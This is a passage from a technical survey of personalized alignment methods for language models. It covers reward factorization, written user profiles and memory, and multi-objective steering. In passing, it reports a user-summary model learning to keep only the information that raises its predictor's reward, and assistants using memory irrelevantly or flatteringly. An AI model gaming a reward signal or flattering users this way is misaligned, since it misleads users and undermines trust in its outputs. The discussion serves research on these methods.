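The tests differ too much to rank the methods by their results. PAL's test is the easiest because each user has one of two possible tastes, and a few comparisons are enough to identify it. On simulated users with more varied tastes, Shenfeld and colleagues found that PAL's answers beat unpersonalized ones 61% of the time after 20 comparisons, compared with 80% for VPL and 85% for PReF.

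The PReF study is the only one in the table in which new people judged personalized answers. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 57% to 77%. The features came from simulated users, so the result shows that they carried over at least partly to real ones. But the personalized answers were always compared with GPT-4o's default answer, so some of the gain could come from changes that nearly everyone liked. Showing volunteers answers written for another user's weights would separate the effect of these changes from the effect of personalization.

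### A retest of LoRe and PReF

Lee and colleagues retested LoRe and did not reproduce its ten-point lead on PRISM. On unseen PRISM users, LoRe scored 59.7% and the pooled reward 60.2%. On PersonalLLM, where each simulated user's reward is a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, LoRe scored 88.6% on the most varied users and the pooled reward 90.5%. This is surprising because those users fit LoRe's assumptions exactly. PReF scored 94.4% on the PersonalLLM users it had trained on and 81.1% on new ones, which suggests overfitting.

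The base models may explain part of the difference. Bose and colleagues trained a single linear layer on top of a strong reward model that they left unchanged. Lee and colleagues retrained all 0.6 billion parameters of a language model, which also gave the pooled reward more room to improve. Either way, factorization alone may not beat a well-trained pooled reward.

### Keeping the uncertainty about a user

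Three comparisons say much less about a person than thirty, but LoRe, PReF and PAL treat the resulting weights as exact in both cases. Lee and colleagues propose Variational Reward Factorization (VRF), which, like VPL, represents a user by a normal distribution in a space of tastes. An encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and VRF combines them by precision:

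$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}$$

If one comparison gives a mean of 0 with standard deviation 1 and another gives a mean of 1 with standard deviation 0.5, the second counts four times as much. The combined mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.45.

Each reward feature has a normal distribution in the same space as the user's. A feature gets more weight the closer its distribution is to the user's in both mean and spread. Because many users share these distributions, a user with little data can benefit from patterns in other people's tastes.

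VRF also makes the prediction more cautious when the features disagree about a pair. With $\Delta\phi_k$ for the difference between the two responses on feature $k$, it computes

$$\mu_\Delta = \sum_k w_{u,k}\Delta\phi_k, \qquad \sigma_\Delta^2 = \sum_k w_{u,k}(\Delta\phi_k - \mu_\Delta)^2$$

and predicts the choice with probability $\sigma\big(\mu_\Delta/\sqrt{1+\pi\sigma_\Delta^2/8}\big)$. For the user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44, so the predicted chance of picking A falls from 80% to 75%.

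Neither formula measures uncertainty reliably. The combined variance $\sigma_u^2$ falls with every comparison, even if the comparisons contradict one another. The discount applies to anyone with mixed weights, including a user who is known for certain to care 80% about detail and 20% about warmth.

VRF still did best in Lee and colleagues' tests. On unseen users it scored 95.1% on PersonalLLM's most varied population, compared with 90.5% for the pooled reward. With real people the lead was smaller: 61.6% against 60.2% on PRISM, and 62.4% against 60.4% on Reddit summaries. Much of the lead comes from the discount, since without it accuracy on unseen PRISM users dropped to 58.1%, below the pooled reward. VRF's predicted probabilities on PRISM were also closer to how often people made each choice, with the average error falling from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Once the language model has processed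 the comparisons, VRF computes a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, compared with 83 to 114 milliseconds for methods that fit the weights by gradient descent.

### Features that people can read

Learned features are not unique, so a developer who wants to know what they represent has to add something to the training objective. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) adds three terms to the training loss for a mixture of experts, in which each expert is a small reward function and a router sets the experts' weights based on the prompt. The first term encourages the router to rely on few experts for any given prompt, the second keeps all the experts in use across the data, and the third penalizes experts whose reward differences are correlated.

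They tried this on questions from Reddit about academic subjects, professional problems, cooking and fiction, without giving the model those categories. They labeled each expert with the category it handled most. With the extra terms, 84.8% of the test questions that activated an expert most strongly came from that expert's category, compared with 60.8% for an ordinary mixture, but overall accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.2%. On a larger dataset, one expert specialized in competition mathematics and another in requests for summaries.

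These experts describe kinds of prompt more than kinds of taste, but they were easier to recombine than those in the ordinary mixture. Wang and colleagues adapted the router separately to each of seven qualities, such as humor or scientific rigor, using 50 comparisons for each. Accuracy rose by 25.8 points to 72.1%, while the ordinary mixture's rose by 9.6 points to 53.5%. For the simulated users in PersonalLLM, who mix many qualities, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points, though the ordinary mixture's fell by 0.7. The large improvement therefore shows that the experts can represent a single unusual criterion, which is simpler than representing a person's preferences.

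### How different the users need to be

If every user in the training data gave detail and warmth equal weight, a model could learn only the sum of the two from their choices. It could then serve those users well but still fail a new user who cares only about warmth. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) tries to determine exactly how much user diversity efficient learning requires, partly to explain why personalized methods beat pooled ones in some studies but not in others.

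Kang considers a fixed, finite set of users. In each round, a random user submits a random prompt and picks one of several responses sampled from the current policy. The learner then refits the features and every user's weights. The learner's regret in a round is how much less the user values the learner's top-ranked response than the best response for that user.

Let $g(x,y)$ be the error in a candidate set of features. User $u$ is affected by this error only through $\mathbf{w}_u^{\top}g(x,y)$. Kang's condition concerns candidates whose user weights are almost right but which still recommend wrong answers. For all of them,

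$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbf{w}_u^{\top} g(x,y))^2\big]$$

must stay above some positive number. In other words, the users' weights must together span the feature directions that can change the best answer. It is enough if they span all $K$ directions, which takes at least $K$ users.

When the condition holds, a simple greedy learner's total expected regret stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds it runs. When it fails, the worst-case regret after $T$ rounds is at least a constant times $\log T$, by Kang's theorem, so the lower bound rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in rounds. This bound applies to every learner whose response probabilities stay within a fixed factor of the reference model's.

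The theorem assumes that rewards are weighted sums of a fixed number of features and that choices follow Bradley–Terry, or its extension to more than two responses. The candidate models must form a closed and bounded set, with rewards that vary continuously. For every user and almost every prompt, the best response must also beat all others by at least a fixed margin. A tie for best response would violate this condition, and Kang suggests treating differences too small to notice as no difference.

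Under those assumptions, the lower bound appears to apply to no cases. Suppose a candidate's weights are almost right and its feature errors barely change any user's reward. It then gives every response almost the right reward, and because the best response leads by a fixed margin, the candidate still ranks it first. The candidate therefore causes no regret, so the condition can't fail. Accordingly, Kang's result for a fixed dataset makes no separate assumption about diversity. In that result, the number of comparisons needed for regret $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

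Showing that diversity is necessary would therefore require a version of the theorem with weaker assumptions, such as one without the fixed margin. Kang's online simulation doesn't show it either, because its ten users met the condition and it included no run with a less diverse group. The newcomer who cares only about warmth is a stronger reason to recruit varied raters, but the theorem covers only the original set of users.

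## Personalizing through written profiles, memory and retrieved examples

In-context personalization relies on text about the user, such as "Ben prefers short answers." This text can go into the prompt of almost any language model, and Ben can read it, whereas a list of user weights works only with the reward features it was fitted to. Some of the methods below also train shared parameters for writing or interpreting the text.

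### From a history to a prompt

A service first has to store something about Ben, such as his past conversations, his choices between responses, or what he has said he likes. Processing all of this for every request takes a lot of compute, so the service condenses it into a profile, retrieves the few past exchanges most relevant to the new request, or does both, and puts the result in the prompt. The prompt may go to the policy, which writes Ben an answer, or to a judge, a language model prompted to predict which of two answers Ben would choose. Researchers mostly test judges and reward models, because they can check a prediction against a recorded choice.

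Commercial assistants already keep memories of their users. Anthropic's Claude has a memory and can search past chats, according to a company help page cited in *Know It, Act on It* (2026). Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) imitated ChatGPT's memory in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*. They had a language model write one to five insights about the user after each interaction and added the growing list to the judge's prompt.

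The imitation memory hardly helped a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge predict people's choices. Accuracy rose from 56.7% to 57.6% for users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, and fell from 54.4% to 54.2% for PRISM users. Knowing that someone has a dog is useful when answering their questions about holidays, but is little help in predicting which of two essays they would prefer.

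### Personas checked against held-out choices

SynthesizeMe, the method Ryan and colleagues propose, is meant for users with about 5 to 15 recorded comparisons. A comparison doesn't come with a reason. If Ben picked the shorter answer, he may have liked its length, its tone or the fact that it was correct. The method guesses at reasons and keeps the guesses that help predict his other choices:

1. A language model that knows nothing about the user guesses which response they picked and explains why. The method discards explanations that led to a wrong guess. It does this for ten random selections of the user's comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts choices it had held back.
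2. The model turns the surviving explanations into a short persona.
3. With the persona in the prompt, the method repeats the search, this time to find the past comparisons that work best as examples.

The final prompt contains the persona and the examples. A random guess between two responses is right half the time, so a correct guess is weak evidence for its explanation. Most of the checking therefore depends on the held-back choices. The median Chatbot Arena user in the test had only seven comparisons, which leaves few to hold back.

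For the test, the researchers assembled PersonalRewardBench from 131 Chatbot Arena users and 723 PRISM users. They kept only users with at least five comparisons, prompts that a language model rated as suitable for personalization, and response pairs on which five automated judges disagreed.

| Added to the 70B judge's prompt | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| Demographic details | – | 53.9% |
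| Running memory | 57.6% | 54.2% |
| Persona only | 53.7% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| Persona and examples | 62.0% | 57.0% |

With this judge, the examples accounted for all of the improvement. The persona was more useful to an 8-billion-parameter judge, which scored 53.7% on Chatbot Arena with neither, 55.1% with examples and 57.4% with a persona. The margins of error on Chatbot Arena are about four points either way, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

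An ordinary pooled reward model did better than any of these prompts. It was trained on thousands of other comparisons from the same two sources, and reached 71.5% on Chatbot Arena and 63.5% on PRISM. Adding personas raised this to 72.2% and 64.0%, gains within the margin of error. So even comparisons chosen to be contentious reflected a good deal of shared taste that a model could still learn.

The personas are also less individual than they look, and many would evidently suit almost anybody. PRISM users wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a language model, and GPT-4o-mini compared these statements with the personas from the 70B model. It rated 56% of the personas a strong match for the right user, but also rated about 47% a strong match for a user picked at random.

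### Training the summarizer and the reward model together

Summaries can be vague or wrong when training doesn't reward useful ones. *RLPF* (2024) found that summaries of people's viewing histories written without such training sometimes copied the input or invented details, such as mentioning *The Godfather* when it wasn't in the person's history. It then trained the summarizer by rewarding it when another model could predict the person's next activity from the summary.

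Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*, apply this idea to preferences and train the predictor as well. Their method, PLUS, has a summarizer $\pi_\theta$ that reads a user's history $c$ and writes a summary $z$. A reward model $r_\phi$ then scores responses with $z$ in its prompt. Both minimize the same loss:

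$$\mathcal{L}(\phi,\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w,z) - r_\phi(x,y_l,z)\big)\big]$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with a text summary in place of VPL's vector. The reward model learns by ordinary gradient descent, but the summarizer needs reinforcement learning because a summary's usefulness can be scored only once it is complete. The summarizer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the user's actual choice. If a vague summary leaves that probability at 50%, the reward is −0.69. If a specific summary raises it to 80%, the reward is −0.22. Training alternates between the two models so that each adapts to the other.

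Nam and colleagues tested this on the simulated users from the VPL experiments, whose choices depend on qualities such as helpfulness or honesty. They also created a test in which a model trained on users who like cats or dogs has to serve users who like birds or rabbits.

| Reward-model accuracy | Two user types | Four user types | Birds and rabbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | 58.1% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
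| VPL | 58.4% | 54.2% | 44.8% |
| Past choices in the prompt | 59.6% | 57.2% | 72.5% |
| Summaries from an untrained summarizer | 59.9% | 56.9% | 85.8% |
| PLUS | 69.4% | 62.1% | 93.7% |
| User's true preference in the prompt | 69.1% | 70.6% | 100% |

With two user types, PLUS did as well as a reward model that was told each user's true preference. Training the summarizer and reward model together was essential. Accuracy with two user types was only 59.3% when GPT-4o wrote the summaries and a larger reward model was trained to read them. Training the summarizer against a fixed reward model gave accuracies between 42% and 53%.

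A summarizer trained this way can learn to keep only the information that raises its reward from the predictor. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that rewards based on log-probability, which PLUS also uses, were particularly prone to this. The summaries came to focus on users' activities and drew little from other sources, because subtler information barely changed the predicted probabilities.

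Results with real people were mixed. For PRISM users who had contributed training data, PLUS predicted choices in new conversations with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for the pooled reward. For unseen users, PLUS was 59.7% accurate, compared with 62.9% for the pooled reward and 65.3% for a distributional reward model. Nam and colleagues attribute this to too little data for such a varied population.

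When GPT-4o was also given the summaries, its personalized answers beat its default ones 72% of the time for unseen PRISM users. A reward model judged those answers, not the users themselves. It took as input each user's survey ratings of qualities such as creativity and factuality, and it had predicted unseen users' real choices with only 62.3% accuracy, slightly worse than the pooled reward. When GPT-4o instead predicted unseen users' recorded choices, the summaries raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 72.1%. The newer GPT-4.1 scored 74.4% with or without them.

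### Preferences that depend on the request

A person who wants brief answers while driving may enjoy a long one in the evening, and a fixed persona can't represent both preferences. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a reward model that writes a new analysis for each request. The model reads three of the user's past choices and any stated preferences, describes what the user probably wants in this case, writes a weighted scoring rubric, and grades each response against it. When one PRISM user asked for music, the rubric gave 30 points to helpfulness, 20 to factual accuracy and 10 to creativity. When the same user asked whether people are responsible for immoral acts, the model left creativity out of the rubric and gave 15 points to openness to philosophical discussion.

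Training begins with sample analyses written by OpenAI's o3 model. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, an analysis receives 1 point if it scores the chosen response higher, plus up to half a point if a judge finds that it covers the user's explicit preferences. A last stage adds harder comparisons.

When it scores a response $y$, P-GenRM can also draw on similar users. The developer groups users into 50 clusters by their inferred preferences and finds the user's $n$ closest neighbors within a cluster. The final score is

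$$s(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j(y) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s'_k(y)$$

where each $s_j$ comes from a separate attempt at the user's own rubric and each $s'_k$ from a neighbor's preferences. The two averages count equally, however many scores go into each.

| Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with SynthesizeMe prompt | 61.1% | 54.7% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
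| Pooled reward model plus SynthesizeMe | 69.8% | 62.8% |
| P-GenRM, one rubric | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| P-GenRM, 32 rubrics | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics and 8 neighbors | 75.9% | 68.1% |

P-GenRM is the first method in this section to clearly beat the pooled reward on both datasets. Part of its lead over SynthesizeMe may come from the stated preferences, which SynthesizeMe doesn't use. The neighbors help less than the design suggests. They mainly save some computation, since 16 rubrics with eight neighbors did about as well as 32 rubrics with none. With 16 neighbors, accuracy fell to 72.6% and 64.6%, below the result for a single rubric. Using eight neighbors without the user's own rubric gave 66.9% and 57.7%.

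The method also needs enough history from each user. On Chatbot Arena, it scored 59.8% with one past choice per user, 64.6% with two and 72.7% with three, and a fourth made no difference. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on an unfamiliar dataset, where reward models ranked the answers of six language models in three subject areas. P-GenRM's average correlation with the reference ranking was 0.638, compared with 0.619 for a much larger general model. That lead is tiny, since swapping two adjacent models in one of the three rankings would produce a difference of the same size.

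*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separates what is stable about a person from what is specific to the current conversation, or episode. An encoder turns each of the user's past choices into a vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest entry in a codebook shared by all users. Someone who likes direct answers at work and someone who likes them when shopping should end up with the same code. A language model then takes the user's codes and the new request and describes what the user would want in this case.

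With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, these descriptions gave 59.4% accuracy on PRISM, compared with 57.2% for SynthesizeMe and 56.3% for no personalization. Putting five retrieved past interactions in the prompt gave 56.5%. The benefit was larger when a request had little in common with the user's history. EpiPersona's accuracy was 4 points lower on such requests than on familiar ones, while SynthesizeMe and another persona-writing method lost 14 to 18 points.

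A second version of EpiPersona outputs a reward directly and scored 58.5% on PRISM with Llama-3.1-8B. On what appears to be the same test, Ryan and colleagues' pooled reward model scored 64.3% with the same base model and more training data. Separating the person from the episode hasn't yet made up for EpiPersona's smaller dataset, though the approach seems sensible.

### Memory over long conversations

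All these methods work from a few choices. But an assistant that someone uses every day accumulates months of conversation, and the useful remark may be one line in a request about something else.

PrefEval, the test in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), measures whether a model follows a preference from earlier in a conversation when a later request makes it relevant. The test covers 20 topics and conversations of up to 100,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In conversations longer than ten turns, the ten models tested followed the preference less than 10% of the time by default. Reminding them to consider the user's preferences helped. A reminder can't restore text that a model has lost, so this suggests the models still had the information but failed to apply it.

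People's preferences also change. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonaMem, which simulates up to 60 sessions between a user and a chatbot. A user may praise pizza in one session and discover a gluten allergy in a later one. The model must then pick the best of four replies to a new message. The wrong replies rely on outdated or irrelevant information. The best models of early 2025 got about 52% right. Across 15 models, accuracy averaged 72% on questions about why a preference had changed, but 43% on recommendations that had to fit the user's current preference.

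*PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests models on preferences that users reveal indirectly, such as a favorite food mentioned in an email they want polished. OpenAI's models of the time answered 37% to 48% of its questions correctly. Cutting the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference, so length wasn't the main obstacle. Models did better when a preference fitted a stereotype of the user (49%) than when it contradicted one (33%). They did worst (17.5%) when they had to distinguish the user's preferences from someone else's.

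Jiang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to keep a written memory. It reads the history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens and rewrites the memory after each one:

$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1})$$

Here $C_i$ is the new chunk and $M_{i-1}$ is the previous memory, which can't exceed 2,048 tokens. The model updates the memory without access to the user's later questions, so it must learn which information tends to be useful. It scored 55.2% on the multiple-choice questions using only the final memory. The same base model scored 53.8% when trained to read the whole history, and GPT-5 scored 45.6%. But the training and test questions came from the same generator, so the small model may have learned patterns specific to that generator as well as a general skill.

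Newer models have improved, but the tests have also become harder. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) covers a user's activity across several platforms and adds recommendations and tasks for agents. Claude Opus 4.8, running in the agent Claude Code, scored highest, at 53.7%, and GPT-5.5 with the full history scored 53.4%. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) replaces simulated users with records of real people's daily lives and tests 54 models on unstated preferences. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 72.9%, within sampling noise of the best result, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 70.0%. Newer versions of a model don't always do better on this benchmark. Claude Opus fell from 64.5% in version 4.5 to 59.9% in version 4.8, before reaching 69.5% in version 5.5.

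Storing a fact doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. *Know It, Act on It* describes this as a safety concern, particularly for health and medical information. For example, an assistant might suggest a recipe with almonds even though the user's nut allergy is stored in its memory.

A system can also use memory too eagerly. In one example from the PLUS experiments, GPT-4o told a user that the autonomy of cats might suit their "appreciation for independence". *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* describes other tests that check for irrelevant personalization, details that leak from one part of a user's life into another, and flattery. Its own method shows users versions of a reply that use their memory differently, then uses their judgments to learn when the memory should affect the answer.

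### Written profiles compared with numeric vectors

Representing a user's preferences as numbers takes less computation than using a written profile. A reward model with shared features needs only a few weights for each user, while a written profile takes up space in the prompt of every request. The profile is still far shorter than the raw history. In *PersonaMem-v3*, reading the full history took about 416,000 tokens per query, compared with a few thousand for a written memory. The effect on response time depended on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash answered in 15 seconds with the written memory and 29 with the full history, but GPT-5.5 took 24 seconds with the written memory and 22 with the full history. P-GenRM needs extra computation because it has to write an analysis before it can give a score.

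Text is easy to reuse across models. Ryan and colleagues found that prompts built with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model improved GPT-4o-mini's predictions, whereas a developer who replaces a reward model usually has to compute its users' vectors again. Text is also easier to inspect than a list of learned weights, because a user can read "prefers short, factual information" and object to it. But a readable profile can still be inaccurate, as the personas that matched random users show.

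Nam and colleagues suggest letting people edit their summaries, and Jiang and colleagues suggest the same for their written memory. Neither paper measured whether edits improve the answers. An edit would also have to apply to everything the model reads. If Ben deletes a sentence from a SynthesizeMe persona, the past comparisons in the prompt still influence the judge in favor of his old taste. P-GenRM infers his preferences again for each request, so his correction would last only if the service stored it as a stated preference.

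## Steering one model among several objectives

If Ben already knows that he wants shorter answers, a service can give him a brevity setting instead of inferring this preference from his history. The developer has to define the objectives in advance, each with its own reward function. The user or the company then sets the weights on these objectives directly, instead of the system learning them for each user.

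### Weighted rewards and the Pareto front

With $M$ objectives, the reward for a given setting is a weighted sum:

$$r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\, r_m(x,y), \qquad w_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m w_m = 1$$

Training then works as in ordinary RLHF, with the same KL penalty. A trade-off is on the Pareto front if no available alternative improves one objective without making another worse.

Suppose a model can give a thorough answer that scores 10 for detail and 0 for brevity, a brief answer that scores 0 for detail and 10 for brevity, or a medium answer that scores 4 on both. Neither of the others beats the medium answer on both objectives, so it is on the Pareto front. With weight $w$ on detail and $1-w$ on brevity, the weighted rewards are $10w$, $10(1-w)$ and 4. One of the first two is always at least 5, so no value of $w$ selects the medium answer. If the medium answer scored 6 on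 both objectives, it would win for any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6. With two objectives, a weighted sum can single out a point only if it lies beyond the straight line between its neighbors on the front, and (4, 4) falls short of that line.

A policy can also alternate between answers. Giving the thorough answer half the time and the brief one half the time averages 5 on each objective, which is a better average score than the medium answer gets. Someone who wants every answer to be tolerable on both objectives would still prefer the medium answer, but no choice of weights can express that preference. The KL penalty helps a little. With equal weights, $\beta = 1$ and a reference model that gives each answer a third of the time, the trained policy gives the medium answer 16% of the time.

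The direct way to offer different weightings of the objectives is to train a separate policy for each one. With three objectives and weights that vary in steps of 10 percentage points, that takes 66 policies. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) proposes a small portfolio of policies that together serve many weightings. Other methods train at most one policy per objective and produce the intermediate weightings after training.

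### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy for each objective, all from the same starting model. They then average the parameters:

$$\theta(\mathbf{w}) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\theta_m$$

The developer can use the user's weights directly, or try several averages on sample prompts and keep the best.

A network's output isn't a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the parameters of two good networks could easily produce a bad one. The method assumes that, for every objective, the averaged model's reward is at least the average of the separate models' rewards. If one model scores 8 for brevity and the other scores 2, a model that averages their parameters equally should score at least 5. This held in the experiments on text, images and simulated walking. Rame and colleagues credit the shared starting model, which keeps the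 parameters close together. The assumption fails for networks trained from scratch, and nobody has fully proved when it holds.

In two summarization tests with LLaMA-7B, averaging two policies gave nearly the same front as training many policies separately. The researchers measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, compared with 0.340 and 1.186 for separate training.

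An averaged model runs as fast as a single model, but each new setting requires a new average. Low-rank adapters make this easy, because the averaged matrix is $W_0 + \sum_m w_m B_m A_m$ and the service needs only one correction per objective. The weakness of averaging is that the models at intermediate settings are never trained. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that under the usual KL penalty, the best policy for a weighted reward is not always an average of the separate policies' parameters.

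In *Personalized Soups*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) used averaging to handle conflicting preferences. They trained six policies in three opposing pairs: simple or expert, concise or informative, and friendly or unfriendly. Averaging one policy from each pair produces a model for any of the eight combinations. With ten such pairs, 20 policies would cover 1,024 combinations, and a developer could add a new preference without retraining the existing policies.

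They compared this with a single policy trained on all eight combinations, with the desired combination described in its prompt. GPT-4 preferred the averaged policies' answers 53% of the time, leaving out ties, but human raters preferred the single policy's answers 56% of the time. The human result deserves more weight because GPT-4 had also supplied the training labels. Both leads are small for a test of only 50 prompts.

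### Writing the weights into the prompt

A single policy can also learn to follow numerical weights. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, use prompts that begin with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." During training, the system draws weights $\mathbf{w}$ from a distribution $p$, puts them in the prompt, and rewards the response using the same weights:

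$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\mathbf{w})}\big[r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y)\big]$$

Each user then costs one extra sentence in the prompt.

The result depends on how the weights used in training are distributed. When training concentrated on nearly equal weights, the policy learned to trade harmlessness against helpfulness, but it barely responded to changes in the weights for humor and helpfulness. Training mostly on extreme weights fixed this. A developer can't know in advance which distribution a new pair of objectives will need.

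MAESTRO changes the distribution $p$ over objective weights during training. It samples weights, scores the policy's responses, shifts $p$ toward the weights with the lowest weighted reward, and trains the policy on weights drawn from the new distribution. In tests with up to three objectives, MAESTRO had the best Pareto front on most tasks. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, about a tenth of the time needed to train separate policies.

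However, the weighted reward can be low even when the policy needs no more practice. In the example with three answers, the best possible weighted reward is 10 when only detail counts and 5 when the weights are equal. MAESTRO would therefore favor equal weights even if the policy were already perfect at those weights. Measuring regret, as Chidambaram and colleagues do for groups of users, would avoid this problem but requires knowing the best achievable reward for each setting. Adding an objective also requires retraining the policy.

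### Combining models' probabilities

Finished policies can be mixed through their outputs instead of their parameters. Each policy trained with a KL penalty is the reference model scaled by $\exp(r_m/\beta)$. If we raise each policy to the power of its weight and multiply, the exponents add up to the weighted reward:

$$\pi_{\mathbf{w}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \prod_{m=1}^{M}\pi_m(y\mid x)^{w_m} \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r_{\mathbf{w}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

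Training on the weighted reward would produce exactly this policy if all the policies share a reference model and $\beta$, and each is fully optimized. In the earlier example, the reference model writes long answers 70% of the time, Ana's policy 95% and Ben's 24%. Mixing the two policies equally gives 70% again, because the opposing rewards cancel. Weights of 0.75 for Ana and 0.25 for Ben give 86%.

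The formula applies to whole responses, and normalizing it would require summing over every possible response. Shi and colleagues therefore apply it one token at a time, picking the token $s$ that maximizes

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \log \pi_m(s \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text so far. This is only an approximation, since a token that every model finds acceptable can lead to a sentence that suits none of the objectives. With equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humor, it achieved 12.8% more total reward than parameter averaging. It did worse than separate training when balancing harmlessness against humor.

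The models can differ in size but must share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Every model has to process every token, so three objectives take roughly three times the computation. Low-rank adapters reduce the memory needed but not the number of passes.

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, use the product formula to find a compromise when no one has specified weights. Like MaxMin-RLHF, they maximize the reward of the worst-served objective. To keep arbitrary constants in the rewards from deciding which objective that is, they first replace each reward with

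$$\tilde r_m(x,y) = r_m(x,y) - \beta\log \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{r_m(x,y')/\beta}\big] = \beta\log\frac{\pi_m(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Any added constant now cancels. The new scale is a convention, though, and doesn't measure how much each person actually gains. The best weights minimize the average over prompts of $\log\sum_y\prod_m \pi_m(y\mid x)^{w_m}$. MPO starts with equal weights and adjusts them using sampled responses, with no further reinforcement learning.

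They tested MPO on Qwen 2.5-7B with the same three objectives, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compare MPO's answers with the reference model's. With $\beta = 0.5$, MPO's lowest win rate on any objective was 53.1%, compared with 50.0% for averaged parameters and 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. With $\beta = 0.1$, the figures were 46.3%, 44.8% and 44.6%, so all three methods lost to the reference model on at least one objective. The averaged model used equal weights while MPO optimized its own, so better weights may explain some of the difference. Adding an objective to MPO requires keeping another policy in memory and searching for new weights.

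### Adding directions to activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a vector of numbers for every token, called an activation. Activation steering changes these vectors and leaves the parameters alone. To find a direction for friendliness, a developer can collect friendly and unfriendly responses to the same prompts, average the activations over each response, and take the mean difference:

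$$\mathbf{v}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\ell}(x_i,y_i^{+}) - \bar{\mathbf{h}}^{\ell}(x_i,y_i^{-})\Big), \qquad \mathbf{h}_t^{\ell} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_t^{\ell} + \alpha\,\mathbf{v}^{\ell}$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer and $t$ the token. A positive $\alpha$ is meant to make the text friendlier and a negative one less friendly. The service stores one vector per trait and layer, and each user needs only a value of $\alpha$ for each trait. But $\alpha$ isn't a weight on a reward, so nothing ensures that the result is on the Pareto front. The developer has to test how much a given value changes the text.

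Steering directions can interfere with one another when several are added at once. Wicaksana, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *SYNC*, found that the layer most receptive to a trait differs between traits and changes as the model writes. SYNC measures how closely each layer's recent activations align with each trait's direction, relative to their usual alignment and to their alignment with the other traits. At each token, it adds each trait's vector at the layer where this measure is highest for that trait.

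The tests covered 28 cases, combining two models, seven traits and two ways of finding directions. SYNC had the strongest effect in 21, and its lead over both alternatives was statistically significant in 15. For power-seeking in Llama-3.1-8B, a one-unit increase in $\alpha$ raised a judge model's score by 0.365 with SYNC, 0.216 with a fixed layer for each trait, and 0.026 with the average of all the directions. But SYNC failed completely for sycophancy in Mistral-7B, where its effect was −0.014, compared with 0.299 for fixed layers.

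Most of SYNC's improvement came from adding the average of all the directions at every layer while the model reads the prompt. SYNC also chooses layers token by token as the model writes, but this made a statistically significant difference to the effect on the intended trait in only one of the combinations tested. The seven traits were all undesirable, such as power-seeking and hallucination, so it remains unclear whether SYNC would work for tastes such as brevity and warmth.

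| Method | Trained or prepared in advance | Specific to each user | Work per response | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate training | One policy per setting | A whole policy | One model | Too many possible settings |
| Parameter averaging | One policy per objective | Weights and an averaged model | One model | Averages may miss the best policy |
| Weights in the prompt | One policy | A sentence in the prompt | One model | New objectives require retraining |
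| Combined probabilities | One policy per objective | Weights | Every model at every token | High computing cost |
| Activation steering | One vector per trait and layer | A multiplier per trait | One model and a few additions | Traits interfere with one another |

### Using a reward while generating

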